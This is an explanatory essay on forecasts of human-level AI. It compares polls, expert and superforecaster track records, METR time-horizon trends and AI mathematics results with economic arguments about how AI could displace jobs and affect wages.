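Anthropic polled its own staff from August 9 to 12, 2026, and 1,334 employees answered. Morning Consult put matching questions to 10,980 American adults later that month. The two groups differed on Nobel-level discoveries and also on their own work. NDTV reports that Anthropic staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%.

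Some of this difference reflects people's own experience with AI. Among staff, 59% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. People who have already seen speedups this large have good reason to expect more.

The poll can't provide a date for HLMI, because an AI could make one Nobel-level discovery and still be useless at most jobs, and if it could do 75% of an engineer's work, the remaining quarter may be the hardest. Anthropic also ran the staff poll itself. Staff evidently don't expect to be replaced soon, since 95% thought Anthropic would have more employees within a year.

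The share of adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 also rose, from 39% in August to 44% in September, when Morning Consult surveyed 7,613 people. A five-point change would very rarely occur by chance alone in samples this large, but it could reflect a difference in who responded.

### Financial interests

Critics often dismiss short timelines as advertising. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei in 2025 of believing that AI is so scary and expensive that only Anthropic should build it. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in a leaked memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear." Both had their own interests, since Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers.

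Laboratories do have an incentive to say that human-level AI is close, because seeming close can help them raise money and attract staff. But LeCun has an incentive to say the opposite, because investors put $1.03 billion into AMI Labs on the premise that LLMs will fall short. Academics face pressure too. In the interview study, one laboratory researcher said that people in universities feared losing funding if they discussed such scenarios, and a PhD student said they risked looking like "a crackpot."

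An interest makes a statement less informative without making it false. The effect can be written as

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of saying it if true ÷ chance of saying it if false)

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and an independent expert predicts it will come by then. If such experts would predict this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 80%. Suppose instead that a company head makes the prediction. If company heads would make it 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise only from 50% to 54%. These numbers are invented, but a company head's prediction should lower your estimate only if company heads are more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

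By the same reasoning, statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. A good example is OpenAI's finding that its progress had sped up only slightly, although a company that wants to avoid regulation might be happy to publish it. Another is LeCun's remark in June that better language models could be a slow path to human-level AI.

Money doesn't explain the differences between these dates very well. Kokotajlo, who works at a nonprofit, gives earlier dates than the head of Google DeepMind, and Erdil, who works for Google DeepMind, gives much later ones. Karpathy changed his mind about agents months before he joined Anthropic in May 2026, and LeCun made his argument before he had a company to promote it.

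People have other reasons to slant their forecasts. Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. Kokotajlo is known for expecting human-level AI soon and Marcus for doubting it, and either would be embarrassed to be badly wrong.

Investors' decisions also don't show which forecast is right. If success would multiply an investment by 20 and failure would wipe it out, an investor breaks even on average with a 5% chance of success. Investors could therefore back AMI Labs even if they think LLMs will probably reach human level first, or back OpenAI even if they think LLMs probably won't.

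## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasters' track records would be better evidence than their motives. Predicted dates for human-level AI can only be checked once they have passed, and all those that have passed were too early. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. That period ended in 2025 without HLMI, but this is weak evidence about their judgment, since they thought it 90% likely that HLMI would take longer.

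The same groups' forecasts of nearer events are a better test of whether researchers tend to expect too much or too little.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and these also clustered around dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

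Armstrong and Sotala agree that they misread their data. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that their database recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. One of the options was "expert authority", which covered experts who gave a hunch without reasons and also non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

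Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the person's field:

| Group | Date 10 to 25 years away | Date more than 75 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts no longer look similar. AI researchers outside the AGI field were half as likely as AGI researchers to choose the popular range.

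The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. A prediction from 1970 could fail by 2012 only if it named a date before then, so any collection of failures leaves out predictions with later dates. People who volunteer a date in public may also be unusually confident. Michie's 1972 poll avoids this second problem because he asked people who might never have volunteered a prediction. Roughly two thirds of them expected human-level machines in twenty or fifty years, and both dates have passed.

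Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting argument, which doesn't depend on the database, is that people become good at judgments when they quickly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may never get it.

### Tasks that came early and tasks that came late

Some of ESPAI's forecasts can already be checked, because the 2016 round also asked researchers when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) reviewed these tasks six and a half years later and judged that AI had managed 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 by then.

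Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect. The researchers scored 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50%" to everything. Their score would have been worse if they had multiplied every predicted wait by 1.5 (about 0.27) or divided it by 1.5 (0.29), so in 2023 there was no sign of a general bias toward early or late dates.

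The researchers were better at predicting how many tasks AI would manage than which ones. According to Levermore's table, they had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then, and AI had managed only four of them. The other four were folding laundry and three tests involving video games. AI had also managed six of the 24 tasks they thought less likely than not, including transcribing speech, writing simple code and answering open-ended questions.

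Levermore scored only the answers from people who named years. Someone could now score the other respondents' ten-year probabilities too, because that period, the shortest they covered, ended in mid-2026.

The next table uses the combined forecasts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, rounded to the nearest year. The outcomes are approximate for tasks that AI managed after Levermore's review.

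| Task | 50% year, as forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late: not met by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Late: not met by early 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | Early: met by early 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 2026 | Early: about 2023 |
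| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Looks late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Early: by 2026 at the latest |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Early: largely met in 2026 |

The researchers' biggest errors were in mathematics. The Putnam problems have known solutions and students solve them in a day, so a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is well past that level. The task about theorems is less clear-cut, because it requires AI to work autonomously and come up with the theorems itself, and people still choose many of the problems. Even so, the researchers' forecast for this task will turn out to be more than thirty years too late unless AI takes decades to learn to pick its own problems.

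Physical tasks, by contrast, have taken longer than forecast. Researchers expected robots to be able to assemble any LEGO set by 2024, but they still couldn't when Levermore checked. The forecast date for truck driving is a year away, but Grace and colleagues report that researchers had already moved it later by 2022.

Driverless taxis provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States in late 2024. For 2027, LEAP's median expert expected 7.3%, while Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, expected 2.2%. Mayland told Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, that AI's capabilities grow faster than they are put to use, because every new city brings new regulations. The small share of trips may therefore reflect regulation rather than an inability to drive. But driving a taxi in a mapped city is easier than driving a truck,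 which may require backing into an unfamiliar loading dock in the snow.

### A coding test with 15 problems

LEAP's experts were more clearly wrong about programming. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

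The forecast was too low, but the percentages make the error look larger than it is. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the forecast for 2026 means about two. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five.

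A study the institute published in September 2025 found that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated how well AI would do on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. One small test could be misleading, but the forecasts were too low on all of these.

### METR's time horizon

Ordinary tests become useless for tracking progress once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR's time horizon avoids this by putting tasks of very different difficulty on one scale. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models try the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The AI may take far less time than that.

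If *h* is a model's 50% horizon, a simple version of the curve is

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then succeed half the time on 27-hour tasks, but would reach 80% only on tasks of 6.75 hours or less, a quarter of the length. The ratio varies because METR's fitted curves can be steeper or flatter than this one, but the 80% horizon is always shorter. People who compare a forecast of the 80% horizon with a measured 50% horizon will greatly overestimate how far AI has beaten expectations.

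Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results at a 50% success rate. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's uncertainty range for that last figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and that METR estimated the times for the rest.

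In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by 10 in a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or a yearly increase of 3.3 times.

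LEAP's question used the 80% measure. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

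The experts seem to have reached their number by extending the old trend, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Some of the sudden jump may also come from the time METR needs to test a model, because the 1.5-hour baseline could only include models METR had already measured.

The experts' longer-range forecast is stranger, because it implies that they expected progress to slow sharply. They gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate by 2030, but on the old trend, a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the 80% horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from May, it would have passed eight hours in October 2026. That is only a guess, because METR's faster rate is for the 50% horizon, though the two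 have grown at similar rates in the past, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*.

People who study these trends professionally were also surprised. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month before felt much too conservative. The old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The 27 hours reported in November is higher, but it was measured on different tasks.

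METR's staff hadn't expected Anthropic's progress to speed up so much either. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate of about 2 times. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

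### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 it had recognized a solution to only one. Armstrong and Sotala used one of the other six, the Riemann hypothesis, as their example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. They thought people could predict "grind," meaning steady work of a familiar kind, much better than they could predict insight.

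In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

A year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Computers have checked both proofs.

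The experts' 10% for 2027 will almost certainly prove too high. LEAP's question depends on recognition by the Clay Institute, which, according to Reynolds's interview, requires that a qualifying outlet publish the solution, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. A proof published in late 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028. Mayland had noticed this and gave 2027 only a 2% chance, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If recognition takes seven years, as it did for the one earlier solution, even the 2030 question will resolve as a "no." Computer checking should shorten the debate about whether the proofs are correct, but it doesn't remove the two-year wait.

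The experts who gave 10% for 2027 had probably overlooked the waiting period, because otherwise they would have needed a published solution within about four months. They were more likely forecasting the solution itself. If so, they gave a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before their deadline. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single solution wouldn't prove that they had judged badly. Two within three months is stronger evidence, although the same improvement in AI led to both, so they aren't independent tests.

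In their written reasons, experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company was within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. Reporters later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and a couple of months off on the date, but another company solved it first. Many experts with low forecasts said that current AI lacked the creativity for such problems and would need an entirely new architecture. The 2026 proofs count strongly against that view.

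ESPAI's respondents were even further off. In 2023, they gave only six of 39 tasks less than a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Solving a Millennium problem was one of the six, and AI did it in three years. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had made forecasts, and the question is stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof might not count, since a mathematician guided Claude through part of the work.

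These results also blur Armstrong and Sotala's distinction. If a company can get an insight by running thousands of agents for four days, then some insights depend on effort and computing power, which are much easier to forecast than inspiration.

### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasters in a study by the research group Epoch AI did better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would stand a year later. Most had found the survey through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, which ran it. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress: half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

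| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
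| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, largely by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those early answers were about 30 percentage points too low. Answers given after it were about 10 points too high, and the two errors roughly canceled out.

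The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. The forecasters were also overconfident about revenue. Some gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges did. For three of the five AI tests, more than 85% of the ranges contained the answer, so those forecasts were slightly too cautious.

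Epoch AI then compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group's forecasts on the five AI tests scored −0.014 on average and the second group's scored +0.059, where higher is better. The gap is small given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would often produce one this big (*p* = 0.39). People who expected HLMI sooner tended to predict higher AI test results, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

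We can't tell from one year of test results whose date for human-level machine intelligence to trust. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland could agree about next year's scores and still give dates for full automation that are many years apart, because Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence of how close it is than Lifland does.

### Whether the misses make the dates too late

The experts' errors give some reason to expect AGI earlier than they do, especially if it doesn't have to do physical work. But we can't calculate a corrected date from these errors, because the same error is consistent with very different dates. Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a panelist expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in four years and AGI to arrive in 24 years, in 2050. AI then reaches the eight-hour milestone in only one year. If the panelist's AGI forecast is also three years too late, AGI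 should arrive in 2047. If everything happens four times as fast as the panelist expected, it should arrive in 2032.

The tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin points out that METR's tasks are scored automatically, seldom penalize mistakes and never require working with others. In most jobs, people have to work out what the task is, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's own data, that AI manages much shorter tasks inside those companies than on METR's tests. The length of task AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. AI agents still fail most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

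On the other hand, revenue measures what customers will pay for, and forecasters underestimated it by more than they underestimated results on any test. This is hard to explain if AI is improving only at exams. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's time-horizon trend showed little about AGI, except that the most aggressive forecasts were probably wrong. The evidence against those forecasts is weaker now that the horizon is doubling about twice as fast.

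These errors matter less for forecasts of HLMI, because its date depends on the last task that machines master. Suppose someone expects machines to master desk work by 2035 and physical work by 2045, and so expects HLMI in 2045. If machines master desk work in 2030 instead, the HLMI date doesn't change unless the new AI also speeds up robotics. If it doubles the pace of robotics from 2030, the remaining 15 years of work take seven and a half, and HLMI arrives in about 2037. AI has advanced in mathematics decades earlier than forecast, but the forecast that machines would do laundry by 2022 failed, which is a reason to doubt that physical work will follow as quickly.

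## How a date for human-level AI bears on jobs

Even if we knew when HLMI would arrive, we wouldn't know when people will lose their jobs, or how many will. Machines can take over a lot of work before they can do all of it, and employers may keep people on for years after machines could replace them. Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun disagree about jobs partly because they expect different things from AI, and partly because they disagree about what happens once a machine can do a job.

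### From a capability to a lost job

For AI to cause lasting job displacement, five things have to happen:

1. AI becomes able to do the work.
2. It does the work for less than a worker costs.
3. Employers start using it.
4. They use it to replace people rather than to help them.
5. The people who lose work, or who never get hired, can't find enough new work elsewhere.

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, names nearly the same factors to explain why forecasts about AI and jobs differ so sharply.

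A company can cut a job before AI reaches human level, if AI can do most of the work and a colleague can cover the rest. But the remaining tasks can be hard to automate. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any job in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. People still direct the complex work and catch the mistakes.

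The second step can fail because computing power is scarce. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo treats AGI as a way to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, so the amount of work it can do depends on how much computing power is available. Restrepo cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform at most 10²¹ operations per second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By those estimates, all the computers together could do the work of 1,000 to 100,000 people. This range is rough, because the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and AI may need far less computing power than a brain for many jobs. Still, AI that is capable of doing everyone's job could arrive long before there is enough hardware for it to do so.

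Employers decide the fourth step. In May 2026 Amodei said that companies can use AI to do the same work with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or to do more with the resources they have. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes the Jevons paradox, the economic idea behind the second option. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power.

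Suppose AI does 90% of a lawyer's job, and each lawyer now spends all day on the remaining 10%. Every lawyer can then handle ten times as many cases, and the number of lawyers depends on how many more cases clients bring:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = growth in output ÷ growth in output per worker

If AI lets each lawyer do ten times as much work, no jobs have to disappear as long as clients bring ten times as much. If they bring only three times as much, 70% of the jobs disappear, even though the profession is doing more work than before. Demand may well grow tenfold for services people have always wanted but couldn't afford, but it won't for annual audits, because a company needs only one a year however cheap it becomes.

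Past technologies didn't cause permanent mass unemployment, mainly because people who lost their jobs could often find new kinds of work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. Amodei replies that the new jobs would mostly be the kind of mental work that AI can also do, according to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*.

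*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives prompt engineering as an example of a new job made up of old activities. Chatbots created the job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. A machine that can already do each of these can do the new job as soon as the job exists.

The date of HLMI matters most at this last step. Before HLMI, people can always do some work better or more cheaply than machines, and those who lose their jobs may be able to move into it. After HLMI, the only such work left is work where being human is itself the advantage.

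### Adoption in three years or ten

For the third step, Scott Alexander estimates the "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do most knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. If AI gains the ability in 2034, the year by which Alexander gives it a 50% chance of doing so, it would be doing half of those jobs in 2037 with a three-year gap, or in 2044 with a ten-year gap.

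On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander bases the ten-year figure on a comparison with personal computers. They took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them, and Alexander sees signs that AI is spreading faster. Regulation could add to the delay, though Alexander notes that it has held back Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years.

The chance that human-level AI arrives and spreads by 2044 is probably well below 50%. If the arrival date and the lag are independent, there is a 25% chance (50% × 50%) that AI arrives by 2034 and then takes less than ten years to spread. The overall chance is higher because AI could also arrive very early, spread slowly, and still meet the 2044 date.

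The lag also affects who loses out. Imagine an industry with 1,000 employees, of whom 40 quit or retire every year. AI takes over 500 of the positions at a steady pace, and the industry hires nobody until it has finished:

| | Three-year lag | Ten-year lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions cut per year | 167 | 50 |
| Total who leave by choice | 120 | 400 |
| Total layoffs | 380 | 100 |

If adoption is slow, most current staff keep their jobs, but the industry is closed to newcomers for ten years. People starting their careers can therefore lose out without appearing in any count of layoffs.

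Alexander also thinks AI will probably surpass the top human experts in most fields before it has finished spreading through ordinary offices. If so, adoption could speed up partway through, because better AI could do more of its own installation.

### What Amodei and LeCun have said about jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. That autumn he told Fox News that AI would first help entry-level workers in fields such as finance and consulting, then soon replace them.

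In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave a reason to expect AI to be worse for workers than earlier technologies: it is a "general labor substitute for humans", a phrase Mint quotes, rather than a substitute for specific jobs. When tractors replaced farm workers, the workers could move to factories, because tractors couldn't do factory work. Amodei thinks AI will spread into most kinds of mental work at roughly the same time, leaving displaced workers fewer jobs to move to.

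In a passage of the essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei expects AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, but thinks AI could be more capable than everyone in one to two years. So even Amodei expects employers to change more slowly than the technology. "Disrupt" is also weaker than "eliminate," since a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

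LeCun replied in April 2026, after a clip of the Fox interview circulated on X. He wrote that Amodei was wrong and "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labor market. According to Financial Express, he told people not to listen to Amodei, Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton or himself on the subject. He instead recommended the economists Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

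When a user noted that the clip was about six months old, LeCun replied that it was "still wrong, destructive, and dangerous." Another user argued that AI, unlike every earlier technology, can replace human agency. LeCun disagreed, saying that people who present AI as "qualitatively different" are deluded, or biased by an interest in making their work seem important. He called Amodei "deluded" again in October, but Forlini reports that remark as part of an argument about effective altruism and the risk of human extinction.

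Amodei's position on job losses has moved back and forth. In May 2026, on stage with JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he suggested when AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% can expand to fill people's time. He immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption." In June he argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology," and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

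Amodei's company is more cautious. In its Economic Policy Framework, published that month, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI "may" become a general substitute for labor if it keeps improving, and that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much." It planned for three scenarios, with unemployment at about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level, but didn't assign them probabilities. In July McCrory wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, whose five-year window runs until May 2030, but it leaves less time for the losses to happen.

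### Expertise, history and the timeline

LeCun is right that building neural networks doesn't teach anyone how employers hire. But if people shouldn't listen to him about jobs, as he advises, his claim that Amodei is wrong carries little weight by itself. Economists can't settle the question alone either, because the number of jobs AI displaces depends on what it will be able to do, and most economists have no special knowledge of that.

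LeCun's argument from history doesn't depend on a late date for human-level AI. Farming, electricity and the internet all changed how people worked, and employment recovered each time. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2030 could still accept this history as evidence that the economy adapts.

LeCun's claim that AI isn't "qualitatively different" from earlier technology depends much more on timing. If AI remains poor at physical work and at judging its own mistakes, as he thinks LLMs will, it will leave people plenty to do, just as earlier machines did. But he also believes that machines will eventually surpass people in all domains. No earlier technology did that, so his comparison can hold only until then.

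A late date for HLMI doesn't rule out Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs either. A junior analyst gathers figures, drafts slides and checks documents. The job doesn't require other abilities that HLMI would need, such as wiring a house or inventing a theory of physics. AI could do enough of the analyst's work for banks to hire half as many analysts in 2029, even if HLMI didn't arrive until 2070. Amodei could also be right that AI will soon outperform everyone but wrong about jobs, if companies are slow to adopt it or find more work for their staff.

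Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment is harder to meet than his forecast about entry-level jobs. Suppose that entry-level white-collar jobs are 12% of all jobs and that unemployment starts at 4%. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise to about 10%, the bottom of his range. For unemployment to reach 20% the same way, entry-level white-collar jobs would have to be about a third of all jobs. Unemployment would therefore reach the top of his range only if AI also displaced many other workers or the initial losses caused a recession.

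### Acemoglu's estimate

The economists LeCun recommended don't all study the same question. Acemoglu's best-known work on AI is about the next ten years, while other economists have modeled what happens once machines can do everything. Anthropic's framework cites Acemoglu for the modest end of the range of possible futures and Korinek and Suh for the extreme end.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying two numbers:

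productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving in one part of the economy raises total output in proportion to the size of that part. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, explains where the first number comes from. One study found that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another suggested that using it would pay off for 23% of those. Acemoglu's average cost saving is roughly 15%, so

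20% × 23% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

That gain is spread over a decade, so it amounts to less than a tenth of a percent a year. The calculation covers only the first two steps from capability to displacement. AI can't help with about 80% of tasks, and most of the rest wouldn't be worth automating, which leaves about 5%.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. His inputs are also a problem because they come from two studies dating from 2023 and 2024. If AI affected 60% of tasks, was worth using for 80% of those and halved their cost, the same formula would give a productivity gain of 24%. That isn't a reliable forecast, since the formula is accurate only for small changes, but it shows that Acemoglu's estimate is modest because of his inputs, not his method.

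Even a small productivity gain can eliminate jobs. Suppose a company replaces a junior employee who costs $60,000 a year with software that costs $51,000. The company saves 15% and the economy is only $9,000 better off, but the employee has lost their job. Savings that small create little new demand, and so little new work for that person. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore strong evidence against an economic boom by the mid-2030s if his inputs are right, but much weaker evidence against Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs.

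### What happens to wages as machines approach every task

Korinek and Suh study an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity and people move to the tasks that remain. Cheap machine work pushes wages up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as fast computers make a good programmer worth more. But it also pushes wages down, because displaced workers have to share a shrinking set of tasks.

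A simple case of their model shows how these effects combine. Suppose there is nine times as much machine capacity as human labor, and that tasks are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of 0.5). If *s* is the share of tasks that machines can do, then until *s* reaches 90%

wage = [(1 − *s*) ÷ (*s*²/9 + (1 − *s*)²)]²

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
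| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Wages more than quadruple by the time machines can do 70% of tasks, then fall back to where they started before machines can do 90%. Output never falls, so the owners of the machines receive what workers lose. In Korinek and Suh's own example, which assumes slightly more capital and tasks that are harder to substitute, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

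This model poses the most serious difficulty for LeCun's argument from history. We would expect wages to rise with automation on the way up to the peak, whether or not a fall follows, so two centuries of rising wages can't show how close the peak is. A date for HLMI or FAOL may also be the wrong date for workers to watch, because in this model wages fall before machines can do everything.

Investment can delay the fall in wages. If machine capacity were 99 times as large as labor instead of nine times, wages in the simple case would peak when machines could do 90% of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, in which workers do better when capital grows quickly relative to automation. But once machines can do every task (the last row of the table), no amount of capital raises the wage, because an hour of human work is worth only as much as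 the machine time that could replace it.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- |
| Some tasks always remain too complex for machines | They rise forever |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse, sooner |
| AI automates many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then recover as capital catches up |

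The 20-year and 5-year figures come from a range Hinton gave in May 2023. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output grows by about 2% a year in the first scenario and up to about ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios.

The last scenario bears most directly on the dispute, because wages collapse even though machines never become able to do every task. In that scenario, LeCun could be right about the limits of LLMs and Amodei right about the disruption. Wages later recover, but that may not help a worker who is 55 when they collapse.

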